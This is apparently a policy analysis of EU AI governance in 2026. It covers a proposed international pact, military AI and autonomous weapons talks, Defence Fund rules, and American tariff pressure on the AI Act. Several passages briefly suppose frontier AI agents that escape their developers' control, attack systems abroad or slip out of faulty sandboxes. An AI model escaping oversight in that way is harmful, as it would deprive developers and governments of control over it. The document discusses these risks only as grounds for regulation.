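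China signed the statements of 2023 and 2025 but neither of the 2026 calls. In July 2025 it proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, and it usually favours bodies open to every state over clubs of American allies. The September call, which would work through the UN, suits this position better than a board that grows out of the G7. But a UN institution is the option the Trump administration is least likely to accept, so a forum that attracts one power may put off the other. The G20 is a possible compromise because China, the US and the EU all belong to it. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement there. China and the US have also begun to discuss AI safety directly.

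The EU is also divided. Sweden's and Belgium's prime ministers had asked for parts of the AI Act to be delayed or reviewed, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz won exceptions for German industry, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Elszabadult MI-modell és titkos kínai paktumok kényszeríthetik térdre az EU-t* (2026). Merz still signed the September call, so a government can want lighter rules for its industry and stricter ones for frontier models. Virkkunen told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, which would leave the EU with little need for a pact. Her claim is doubtful, because the Act may not cover unreleased models and gives the Commission no power to stop an agent that attacks Europe from a country where the developer does not do business with the EU.

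Governments that ask for new institutions have also been slow to set up the ones the law already requires. By early November 2026, more than a year after the legal deadline, ten member states had only provisionally chosen an authority to enforce the AI Act and six had not chosen one, according to a Politico article that the Armenian site Mitk translated. Hungary was one of the six. A negotiator from Washington or Beijing could easily bring this up in response to Hungary's proposal, although the delay doesn't make the proposal wrong.

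Some governments have asked for preparations that the EU can make without foreign partners. Finland and Estonia want an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents, and Hungary has proposed national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The drafted clause could use the same contact points. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI in Dublin in November and will discuss it again on 5 February 2027.

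### A pact without the United States and China

Critics doubt that an agreement can do much if the two leading powers stay out. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* makes this point about the Paris Call. Such a pact might bind only governments and companies that were already careful, and if it slowed them down, less careful ones would gain an advantage. The treaty banning landmines is a discouraging precedent. The United States, China and Russia never joined it, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, five EU states on or near Russia's border decided that staying in was too risky and left between December 2025 and February 2026.

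Supporters reply that early members write the terms and others join later. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It banned members from importing those chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. However, the United States was a leading supporter from the start, and industry was developing substitutes that it could sell, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute for a frontier model.

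The effect of a pact on AI would depend on reaching foreign companies even if their governments refused to join. Suppose the pact cut a certain kind of incident by 20% wherever it applied. If it covered only developers based in member countries, and they did 5% of the world's frontier development, it would prevent 1% of such incidents. If members also required foreign developers to comply before selling to their citizens, and this brought in developers responsible for another 50%, it would prevent 11%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without their government, which gives some reason to think that companies can be reached this way, although the promises they signed were voluntary. They might fight a condition that could delay a release by 90 days, and the US government would probably help them.

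Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues instead that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that Europe and the United States could restrain them now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his remarks). He is right that enforcement is more urgent. Diplomats can negotiate without taking time from the AI Office's lawyers, but both enforcement and an agreement need people who can test frontier models, and the office has few of them. If those testers have to choose, they should evaluate a model already on the market before working on another declaration.

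The two can also support each other if the first agreement is small. The Commission could try out the drafted clause with Canada, Norway, Singapore and Australia. All four signed the September call, and all but Norway already test models with the AI Office. The clause would initially apply to models sold in those markets. It would require notice and a joint meeting but not an automatic pause, which would need new laws. A year of notices would show how often models cross the threshold and whether governments can agree within 14 days on what to do. The United States and China would not have to approve the clause, and either could join after seeing how it worked.

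## Seeking limits on military AI

A trial of the drafted clause would cover models on civilian markets. Armies buy AI too, but the EU cannot use its strongest instrument, the AI Act, to regulate military AI. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

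The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies excluding military AI partly by member states' responsibility for national security. It adds that international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force. That argument would be stronger if governments had agreed on rules for AI weapons. The general laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty specifically covers them, and the Framework Convention excludes national defence.

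### A model with two kinds of customer

A lot depends on the word "exclusively". Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model to European banks and to a defence ministry.

| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the same model to the banks and the ministry | Yes, to the model and its developer |
| The ministry builds a targeting system on the model and uses it only in war | No |
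| The developer trains a separate version for the ministry alone | Unclear |
| A company builds an image-analysis system on the model and sells it to armies and police forces | Yes, to the system and the company, but not to an army's use of it |
| Police borrow a military surveillance system to watch a city | Yes, and the police should make sure that it complies |

The third case is unclear because the military exclusion mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the Act has no military exclusion for models. The developer could reply that the Act does not affect member states' national security powers, and that its drafters are unlikely to have wanted the EU to inspect a model built for one army. A court would probably accept these arguments for the separate version but not for the model that the banks use.

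Covering the shared model under EU rules has some value for safety. If the AI Office finds that the model helps too much with cyberattacks and the developer retrains it, the ministry may get the safer version as well. But the office's tests won't show whether the model can distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and the ministry has little reason to report the model's failures to Brussels.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security, which the Act excludes, is also hard to tell apart in practice from public security, which it covers. A private contractor may still have to follow EU privacy law when it handles Europeans' data for a security service, because the EU's Court of Justice has limited that law's national security exemption to purely governmental activity.

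### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Armies already use such weapons in Ukraine, though they are not yet widespread, according to Stop Killer Robots' campaign brief *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The convention has one encouraging precedent, a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. But its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

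An expert group had a mandate to work on autonomous weapons until the end of 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, Stop Killer Robots reported. Delegations still disagreed about the wording in early 2026, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that the draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations. The report contained elements for an instrument, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn them into a binding protocol.

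The convention's five-yearly review conference discussed the matter from 16 November. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's account, reports that Russia obstructed the talks from the first day, while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept.

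The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. An expert group now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and it can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both are right, but because the group works by consensus, it could also spend two years on a text that one government then rejects.

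### What the EU could do with two years

The EU is not a party to the convention, so it depends on its member states, and all 27 must normally agree on a common foreign policy position. The European Parliament called for a common position in 2018, along with an international ban on weapons that strike without meaningful human control. In 2022 it again demanded negotiations on a binding ban. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, considers Parliament the most explicit voice in the EU, but these resolutions are not binding.

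The governments disagree more. Three of them co-sponsored the November proposal, but Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the countries that oppose new binding law and prefer a voluntary agreement. It also says European states generally support a protocol or are open to one, so the French and German objections may be partly about timing.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as governments did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Russia, the United States and Israel would then lose their veto but would probably not join. Some EU states might not join either, since several have just left the landmine treaty because of Russia. Supporters in the EU should use the two years to agree on definitions and on which weapons to prohibit. If the group is still deadlocked in 2028, they can take the same text to another forum.

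### Votes in New York and signatures in Spain

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few military powers can't block its resolutions. In November 2025, 156 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that urged the Geneva group to complete its work with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Such majorities put pressure on the holdouts, but the resolutions don't bind them.

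Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the most recent, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration with 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also encourage states to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government could sign and still disclose nothing.

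More than 50 countries endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school. The United States and China each backed at least one of those declarations, but neither signed the one in Spain. Delegates quoted in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate.

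Others signed later, and by July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries, 22 of them in the EU. The five EU states that had not signed were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, which may explain their caution. But Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, signed, and so did Ukraine, so a nearby threat does not by itself prevent a government from accepting principles this mild.

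### What the European Defence Fund may not finance

The EU has more control over its own spending. The European Defence Fund has €9.45 billion for military research and development from 2021 to 2027, but it does not pay for the production or use of weapons.

Parliament first tried to ban financing for fully autonomous weapons in the law on the Fund's €500 million predecessor, but the Council had the ban removed in 2018, according to EUobserver's *'Killer robot' projects eligible for EU defence fund*. Parliament then added a narrower rule to the law on the present Fund, and all 27 governments voted for that law in 2021. Turek points out that some of them had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks but accepted it here as a legal test.

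Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) first excludes any product that international law already prohibits. It then rules out money for developing lethal autonomous weapons that would attack people "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". The Fund may still finance early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. Applied to five invented projects, the rule gives these results:

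| Project | Can the Fund finance it? |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks soldiers, with no way for an operator to intervene | No |
| The same drone with a link that lets an operator check and cancel each attack | Yes, if the control is meaningful |
| A drone that attacks tanks on its own | Unclear, because a tank has a crew |
| A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles | Yes |
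| Software that recommends human targets to an officer | Yes, if the officer can make a real decision |

Parliament's first draft excluded weapons "without meaningful human control" from the European Defence Fund. The final text excludes only weapons that don't allow such control, so a company can argue that its drone qualifies because it has a manual mode, even if soldiers will seldom use it. The rule also doesn't stop a member state from developing an excluded weapon with its own money. EU states spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, and the Fund averages €1.35 billion a year, or about 0.4% of that.

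Applicants must first assess their own projects, stating which functions will be autonomous, whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate, and how people will keep control. The Commission screens the answers with independent experts, examines the difficult projects more closely, and can attach conditions to the funding or reject the proposal. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". The Commission could respond to this criticism by publishing anonymised decisions. Turek suggests that its officials explain in international talks how they apply the test. This could be the EU's most useful contribution in Geneva, because few governments have had to apply such a test to real projects.

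The rule may soon change, because the Fund ends in 2027. The Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) gives the governments' position on its successor. The governments would refuse to fund lethal autonomous systems that "operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control" or cannot comply with the laws of war. This exclusion is broader than the current one because it isn't limited to strikes against humans and has no exception for defensive systems. But it drops the requirement for human control over each decision to select and attack a target.

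Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into an area to attack any enemy soldiers they find over the next six hours, and cannot contact the drones after launch. The present rule would very probably deny funding to develop such a drone. Under the Council's wording, the manufacturer could argue that the commander's order was enough. Parliament, which still has to agree to the new law, should accept the broader coverage but insist on human control over selecting and engaging targets.

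### Rearmament and American systems

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made European governments less willing to give up useful weapons. In a June 2025 letter reported by Reuters (2025), von der Leyen and Kaja Kallas, the High Representative, described a large gap "after years of underinvestment" in defence. Autonomy also has a practical military use, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is harder to stop. If a strict limit kept European armies from using such drones while Russia used them, more Europeans might die.

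That is a good argument against banning all autonomy, but not against every limit. An army can let drones attack vehicles autonomously in areas without civilians but require a person to approve any attack on people. Ukraine needs drones more than any EU state does, and it still signed the A Coruña declaration.

Dependence on American systems complicates the choice. A European army that buys an American targeting system may be unable to inspect its test results or change how long an operator has to cancel a strike. The Defence Fund therefore generally excludes companies under foreign control, unless their host state approves guarantees, and it doesn't allow foreign governments to restrict the results of the work it funds. For production and joint purchases, the Council also wants to cap foreign components at 35% of the cost of a product's components. An AI model could be a small part of that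 cost, so the cap might do little to reduce dependence on American models. The Council also wants to require that manufacturers be legally able to replace restricted components, which would help more.

European military AI systems would let governments set their own limits, but they would also add competitors under pressure to catch up. Funding these systems reduces risk only if governments also set those limits.

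### Escalation, errors and haste

Military AI could start or widen a war faster than people can intervene. Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 radar contacts a day and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack. If it responds by itself, it will respond to a false alarm every ten days. Officers who catch 95% of false alarms would reduce that to about once every 200 days. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The Defence Fund's rule doesn't cover this danger well, because it allows funding for early warning systems. The Commission could make such grants conditional on a person confirming an alarm before any weapon responds.

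Unreliable systems can kill the wrong people even with an operator present. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and killed three airmen. The crews had little time to question the computer's identification. The time available for review depends partly on staffing. Antena 3 reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war in Iran. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. A large army can provide that many reviewers when targets don't move. The Geneva talks could address errors like those of the Patriot batteries by restoring the draft's language on predictability and reliability.

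Haste makes both dangers worse, because an army that expects its enemy to deploy a system first has a reason to cut testing short. Developing military AI quickly and ensuring that it is used responsibly compete for the same months before deployment, although one participant in A Coruña told Reuters that the urgency of the two "go hand-in-hand". The Defence Fund gives companies a modest incentive to test thoroughly, since it normally covers up to 80% of the cost of testing and certification but only 20% of the cost of a prototype. It could go further by withholding the final payment until independent testers have tried the system under jamming and deception.

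## Responding to American pressure on EU rules

Dependence on American technology also affects how the EU regulates civilian AI. A government that relies on another country for weapons, cloud computing and chips has more to lose in a dispute over fines. Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has opposed EU digital rules with tariff threats, visa bans and refusals to cooperate. Most of this pressure has concerned laws other than the AI Act.

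### Two years of threats

| Date | American step | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump tells officials to consider tariffs over foreign digital taxes and rules | Digital taxes and platform laws |
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU objects to the draft Code of Practice | AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and platform laws |
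| November 2025 | The commerce secretary links relief on steel and aluminium to softer digital rules | Platform laws, mainly |
| December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans from the United States | Digital Services Act |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff on EU countries planning digital taxes | Digital taxes |
| July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation after a fine on Google | Digital Markets Act |
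| September 2026 | Trump rejects international control of AI at the UN | Global AI rules |
| Autumn 2026 | The United States declines to join a G7 group on testing and incidents | Cooperation on AI safety |
| November 2026 | The US trade representative proposes a 15% tariff on EU goods | Industrial overcapacity |

On 24 November 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, met EU ministers in Brussels and suggested that the two sides could resolve the 50% American tariff on European steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called this blackmail. A month later, the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and four campaigners against hate speech and disinformation. Breton had overseen the drafting of the AI Act, but the department accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

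The 2026 tariff threats followed the same pattern. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes one aimed at new taxes on digital services. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked in July for a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump then said he was launching an investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. It would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

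Trump may never have opened the investigation. On 28 November, a campaigner's opinion article in Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to start it formally.

Trump can no longer impose tariffs as quickly as he did in 2025, because the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026. His administration has since relied on Section 301, which requires an investigation first. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the overcapacity investigation opened on 11 March and led to proposed tariffs on 25 November, with hearings from 25 January 2027. If a digital investigation opened in January and took as long, the EU would not see proposed tariffs until about mid-September.

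The overcapacity case could become a shortcut for American pressure on EU rules. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) lists the EU among the targets. *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that the proposed 15% rate matches the ceiling in the trade deal that the EU and the United States made at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and that the Commission expects Washington to respect that ceiling. But under the proposal, the rate would be 20% if the United States finds the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. EU goods exports to the United States are worth roughly €500 billion a year, so five more percentage points could add up to €25 billion a year in duties before exemptions. One of the EU's 2025 commitments was not to adopt network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecom companies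 for traffic. Townhall complains that a committee of the European Parliament is now considering them.

On AI itself, the administration has so far mostly refused to cooperate. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. France then tried to create a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States refused to join the other six countries in a statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*. A White House official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy. France intended to try again in December.

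None of the tariff threats in the table was specifically about the AI Act, so the Commission probably has more room to enforce it than the headlines suggest. That could change after the first large fine on an American AI developer.

### The American case and the European reply

American critics think EU rules punish success. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026) repeats a list Trump posted of what Europe had taken from American companies: $15 billion from Apple, $3 billion from Meta, $2.5 billion from Amazon and over $18 billion from Google. Townhall adds that Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, called a fine on Google of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream". Remarks like this make it hard to persuade Americans that the fines protect competition.

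But the list is a poor guide to the AI Act, because none of that money came from AI Act fines. Most of Apple's $15 billion is probably the €13 billion in unpaid Irish tax that the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay in 2024. RedState's figures also weaken the charge that Europe spares Chinese companies. Ireland's regulator has fined TikTok €875 million in total, compared with the €1.2 billion fine on Meta that the article cites. Europeans can also point out that American companies benefit from these laws. Most complaints under the Digital Markets Act come from American companies such as Oracle, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Friendlier Congress, restless president*.

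Critics of the AI Act itself have a better argument about cost. CEPA objects that start-ups must pay auditors and write long technical documents before they can sell anything, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release a product and then monitor it. This objection applies mainly to the rules for high-risk systems. The duties on frontier models fall on a few companies that can afford them, including France's Mistral.

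Americans also object that EU law reaches beyond Europe, since the Act sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover and applies to companies with no European office. The usual reply is that anyone who sells in a market must follow its rules, just as a Japanese carmaker must meet American crash standards. The United States also applies its export rules to some foreign-made products.

That reply doesn't fully answer the concern about model weights. The Commission can demand the weights of a model that may be very good at hacking, and a leak from the Commission would endanger Americans too. It could address this concern without giving up any power by evaluating such models on the developer's computers, so that it never holds a copy.

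### What the omnibus postponed and what it kept

The AI omnibus is the best available test of whether American pressure has weakened the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick made his offer in Brussels. It was part of a larger package that also covered privacy and cybersecurity law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Parliament and the Council dealt with the AI part first so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June.

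The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or, for regulated products, August 2028. Part of the effect is permanent, because a company that sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell the same version for years.

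It also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, extended relief for smaller companies, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI.

Providers of general-purpose models gained almost nothing. The dates for their duties and for the Commission's power to fine them did not change, and the AI Office gained authority over more of their systems. One small change helped providers. The Commission can no longer give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a decision that carries out a law. The EU justifies this by pointing to the Code's limited legal effect. Providers can still rely on the Code, but the Commission has one fewer option if companies refuse to sign.

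### Three explanations for the delay

Each possible cause would have left a different mark on the text.

| Main cause | What it would predict | What the omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Relief for frontier developers and large platforms | Left the developers' duties in place and gave the AI Office more power over both |
| European industry and competitiveness policy | Relief for manufacturers and smaller firms | Moved machinery out and eased duties for smaller firms |
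| Late standards | Delay only where companies need standards, ending once these are ready | Delayed the high-risk duties, but to fixed dates |

Pressure from European industry best explains why the Commission moved to loosen EU technology rules. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, criticised the burden of these rules in his September 2024 report on competitiveness, before Trump's re-election. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission was also loosening rules in which Washington had little interest, such as the conditions for farm subsidies.

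Late standards were a real problem too, since companies cannot easily prove that they meet a requirement when nobody has agreed how to test it. The Commission's proposal would have started the high-risk duties earlier if the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, which give companies the extra time even if the standards are ready sooner. The missing standards also can't explain why the EU relaxed the duty to train staff, which companies could meet without a technical standard.

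American pressure is harder to rule out as a cause of the delay to the high-risk rules than the table suggests. American companies sell recruitment software and other high-risk systems in Europe, so they gain from the delay too. Governments that feared tariffs may also have been more willing to accept what their own industries wanted. But Washington's one clear demand about the AI Act, in April 2025, concerned the Code for general-purpose models, and the EU finished the Code and kept the underlying duties. The EU would very probably have delayed the high-risk rules even without any threat from Trump.

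Better evidence could change this judgement. Internal drafts would show whether officials planned the delay before or after particular American demands, and minutes would show whether they discussed tariffs when they chose the new dates. Researchers could also compare governments with similar industries but different exposure to American tariffs. If the more exposed ones pushed harder for delay, the threats probably mattered. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the Commission still proposes a further delay, late standards were probably never the main reason.

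The omnibus is a limited precedent because it shows how the EU treats rules that its own companies dislike, and few European companies would object to strict enforcement against OpenAI. The Commission's decision on proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, expected by January 2027, will test American influence more directly. The decision is due just before the tariff hearings, so the Commission has a reason to wait. It could avoid suspicion by publishing a date for the decision now.

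### When a threat works

Suppose the EU would gain €3 billion by enforcing a duty on frontier models, mostly by preventing cyberattacks. Giving in to an American threat would forfeit that gain and invite more threats, at an expected cost of another €2 billion. The threat therefore succeeds if the expected cost of defying it is more than €5 billion.

The United States threatens a tariff that would cost the EU €10 billion. If the EU is ready to retaliate, the chance that Trump imposes the tariff falls from 60% to 30%, but retaliating would cost Europeans another €3 billion in higher prices.

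| Situation | Expected cost of enforcing (€ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The EU is not ready to retaliate | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Give in |
| The EU is ready to retaliate | 0.3 × (10 + 3) = 3.9 | Enforce |
| The same, plus a 3% chance that the United States restricts cloud services, chips or military support, costing €100 billion | 3.9 + 0.03 × 100 = 6.9 | Give in |
| The same, but European substitutes limit that loss to €30 billion | 3.9 + 0.03 × 30 = 4.8 | Enforce |

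The EU's dependence on American products changes the result even though the US will probably never exploit it. In this example, a chance of just over 1% of losing €100 billion is enough to make the EU give in. Substitutes can be worse than the American products and still help, as long as they make losing those products bearable.

Being ready to retaliate helps only if it changes Trump's decision. If the chance of a tariff stayed at 60%, this readiness would raise the expected cost to €7.8 billion. It is worthwhile here only if it lowers the chance of a tariff to below about 38%.

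These figures are invented, but Europe does depend on American technology. American companies have around 70% of the European cloud market. In August 2025 Trump threatened to raise tariffs and restrict chip exports, and in September 2026 the White House briefly asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) describes allies' worries about such restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that leaders at that summit discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. A government that wants to be a trusted partner may hesitate to fine the company that supplies the model.

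The EU also has some leverage, because the American military relies on European bases to project power. The European Council on Foreign Relations argues that the war with Iran has made those bases more valuable. But someone in Brussels would have to link them to AI rules, and the governments that control the bases mostly want to use that leverage to keep American troops in Europe.

### Conceding and delaying

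The EU could offer to drop a proposed tax on large companies rather than give up AI safety. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, has proposed that the EU tax companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that the tax needs every member state's agreement and that Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. The EU will therefore probably never adopt it, and would lose little by offering to drop it in return for American participation in France's G7 group. That participation could speed up warnings about a model that escapes its developer's control. However, the US government might accept the offer and then make a new threat.

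Narrowing the duties on frontier models would be a much worse concession. The United States has no binding federal equivalent. Its main alternative is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September, which is 308 words long, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. If the EU weakened its rules, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose one of the few legal reasons to assess loss of control before a release. Developers could also rush their releases, because each would expect its competitors to test less.

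The harm from delay depends on which part of the Act is delayed. Postponing the rules for recruitment software leaves some applicants exposed to unfair decisions but hardly affects the risk from engineered pathogens or escaping AI agents. During a six-month delay in a case about a frontier developer's faulty sandboxes, the developer could test several new models in them.

### Enforcing quietly

The Commission could also enforce the Act without seeking publicity. It can ask for information, evaluate a model and make a company's promises binding without imposing a fine. Suppose that in the example this approach keeps €2.5 billion of the €3 billion benefit, but reduces the chance of a tariff to 20% and the chance of wider restrictions to 1%. The expected cost is 0.2 × 13 + 0.01 × 100, or €3.6 billion, compared with €4.5 billion at stake. In that case, the EU can enforce the duty while still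 depending heavily on American technology.

The Commission could use the White House accord for this. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to announce controls to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The AI Office could request the auditors' findings from the companies whose models it supervises. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code but signed the accord, so it would struggle to argue that such an audit is unreasonable.

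A serious weakness of quiet enforcement is that if a company repairs a fault in private, its competitors don't learn what the Commission expects, and the public can't tell whether the Commission reached a settlement or gave in. The Commission should therefore publish each binding promise, with a description of the fault that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

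In 2023, the EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation (EU) 2023/2675, to resist this kind of pressure. It applies when another country uses or threatens measures on trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. Lutnick's offer on steel arguably fits this definition, but the visa bans probably don't because they don't restrict trade.

The Commission examines the case, normally within four months. The Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion. If talks with the other country fail, the Commission can propose countermeasures to a committee of member states. These can include tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts and suspension of some intellectual property rights. Limits on services matter most in a dispute with the United States, because American technology companies earn so much in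 Europe.

The process could easily take more than six months, though nothing prevents the EU from moving faster. Four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block the decision in the Council, and Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland together have about 37%. In January 2026 President Macron wanted the EU to use the instrument after Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. That may show that the prospect of retaliation works, but falling share prices could also explain why he backed down.

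Retaliation could raise AI risk if the EU chose the wrong targets. Cutting off American AI services would deprive European hospitals and banks of tools they use to find weaknesses in their software. The US government could respond by stopping its institute's joint tests with the AI Office, and Europeans would then learn less about dangerous models. The EU should leave cybersecurity tools and joint testing out of any countermeasures, and start with public contracts for which European or Asian suppliers can compete.

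### Congress and the states

The new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January 2027. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported in September that House Democrats were circulating a letter asking Trump to lead international work on AI rules. Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. These measures are close to those in the EU's Code.

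Bertoldi and Buti explain in *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* that most bills still need 60 of the 100 senators, more than the Democrats have. Trump has also threatened to veto AI regulation, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Because he keeps control of trade and foreign policy, European politicians and analysts warn against expecting too much, Echikson and Bologa (2026) report in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*

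Congress can investigate companies without the president's signature. Leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January their committees can demand documents. The AI Office could ask the developers to send it the same reports at the same time, which would be faster than the five days the Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

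EU officials who testify in Washington should bring evidence of what their tests and information requests have found. A bill that looks European could lose the Republican votes it needs. The officials should also be wary of treating every critic of the technology companies as an ally on safety. Much of the campaign concerned data centres, and voters in ten states approved moves towards moratoriums on building them. A moratorium may lower electricity bills, but it doesn't make a model safer, and the developer can build elsewhere.

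Cooperation with US states is easier to start. California already receives incident reports from frontier developers, and New York soon will. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for their agreements with foreign powers, so the EU would have to keep any arrangement informal. Within the limits of their secrecy rules, officials in Brussels and Sacramento could compare how they classify incidents and which company answers they found inadequate. If a developer told California that an incident was serious but told the AI Office it was minor, both would have a reason to ask why.

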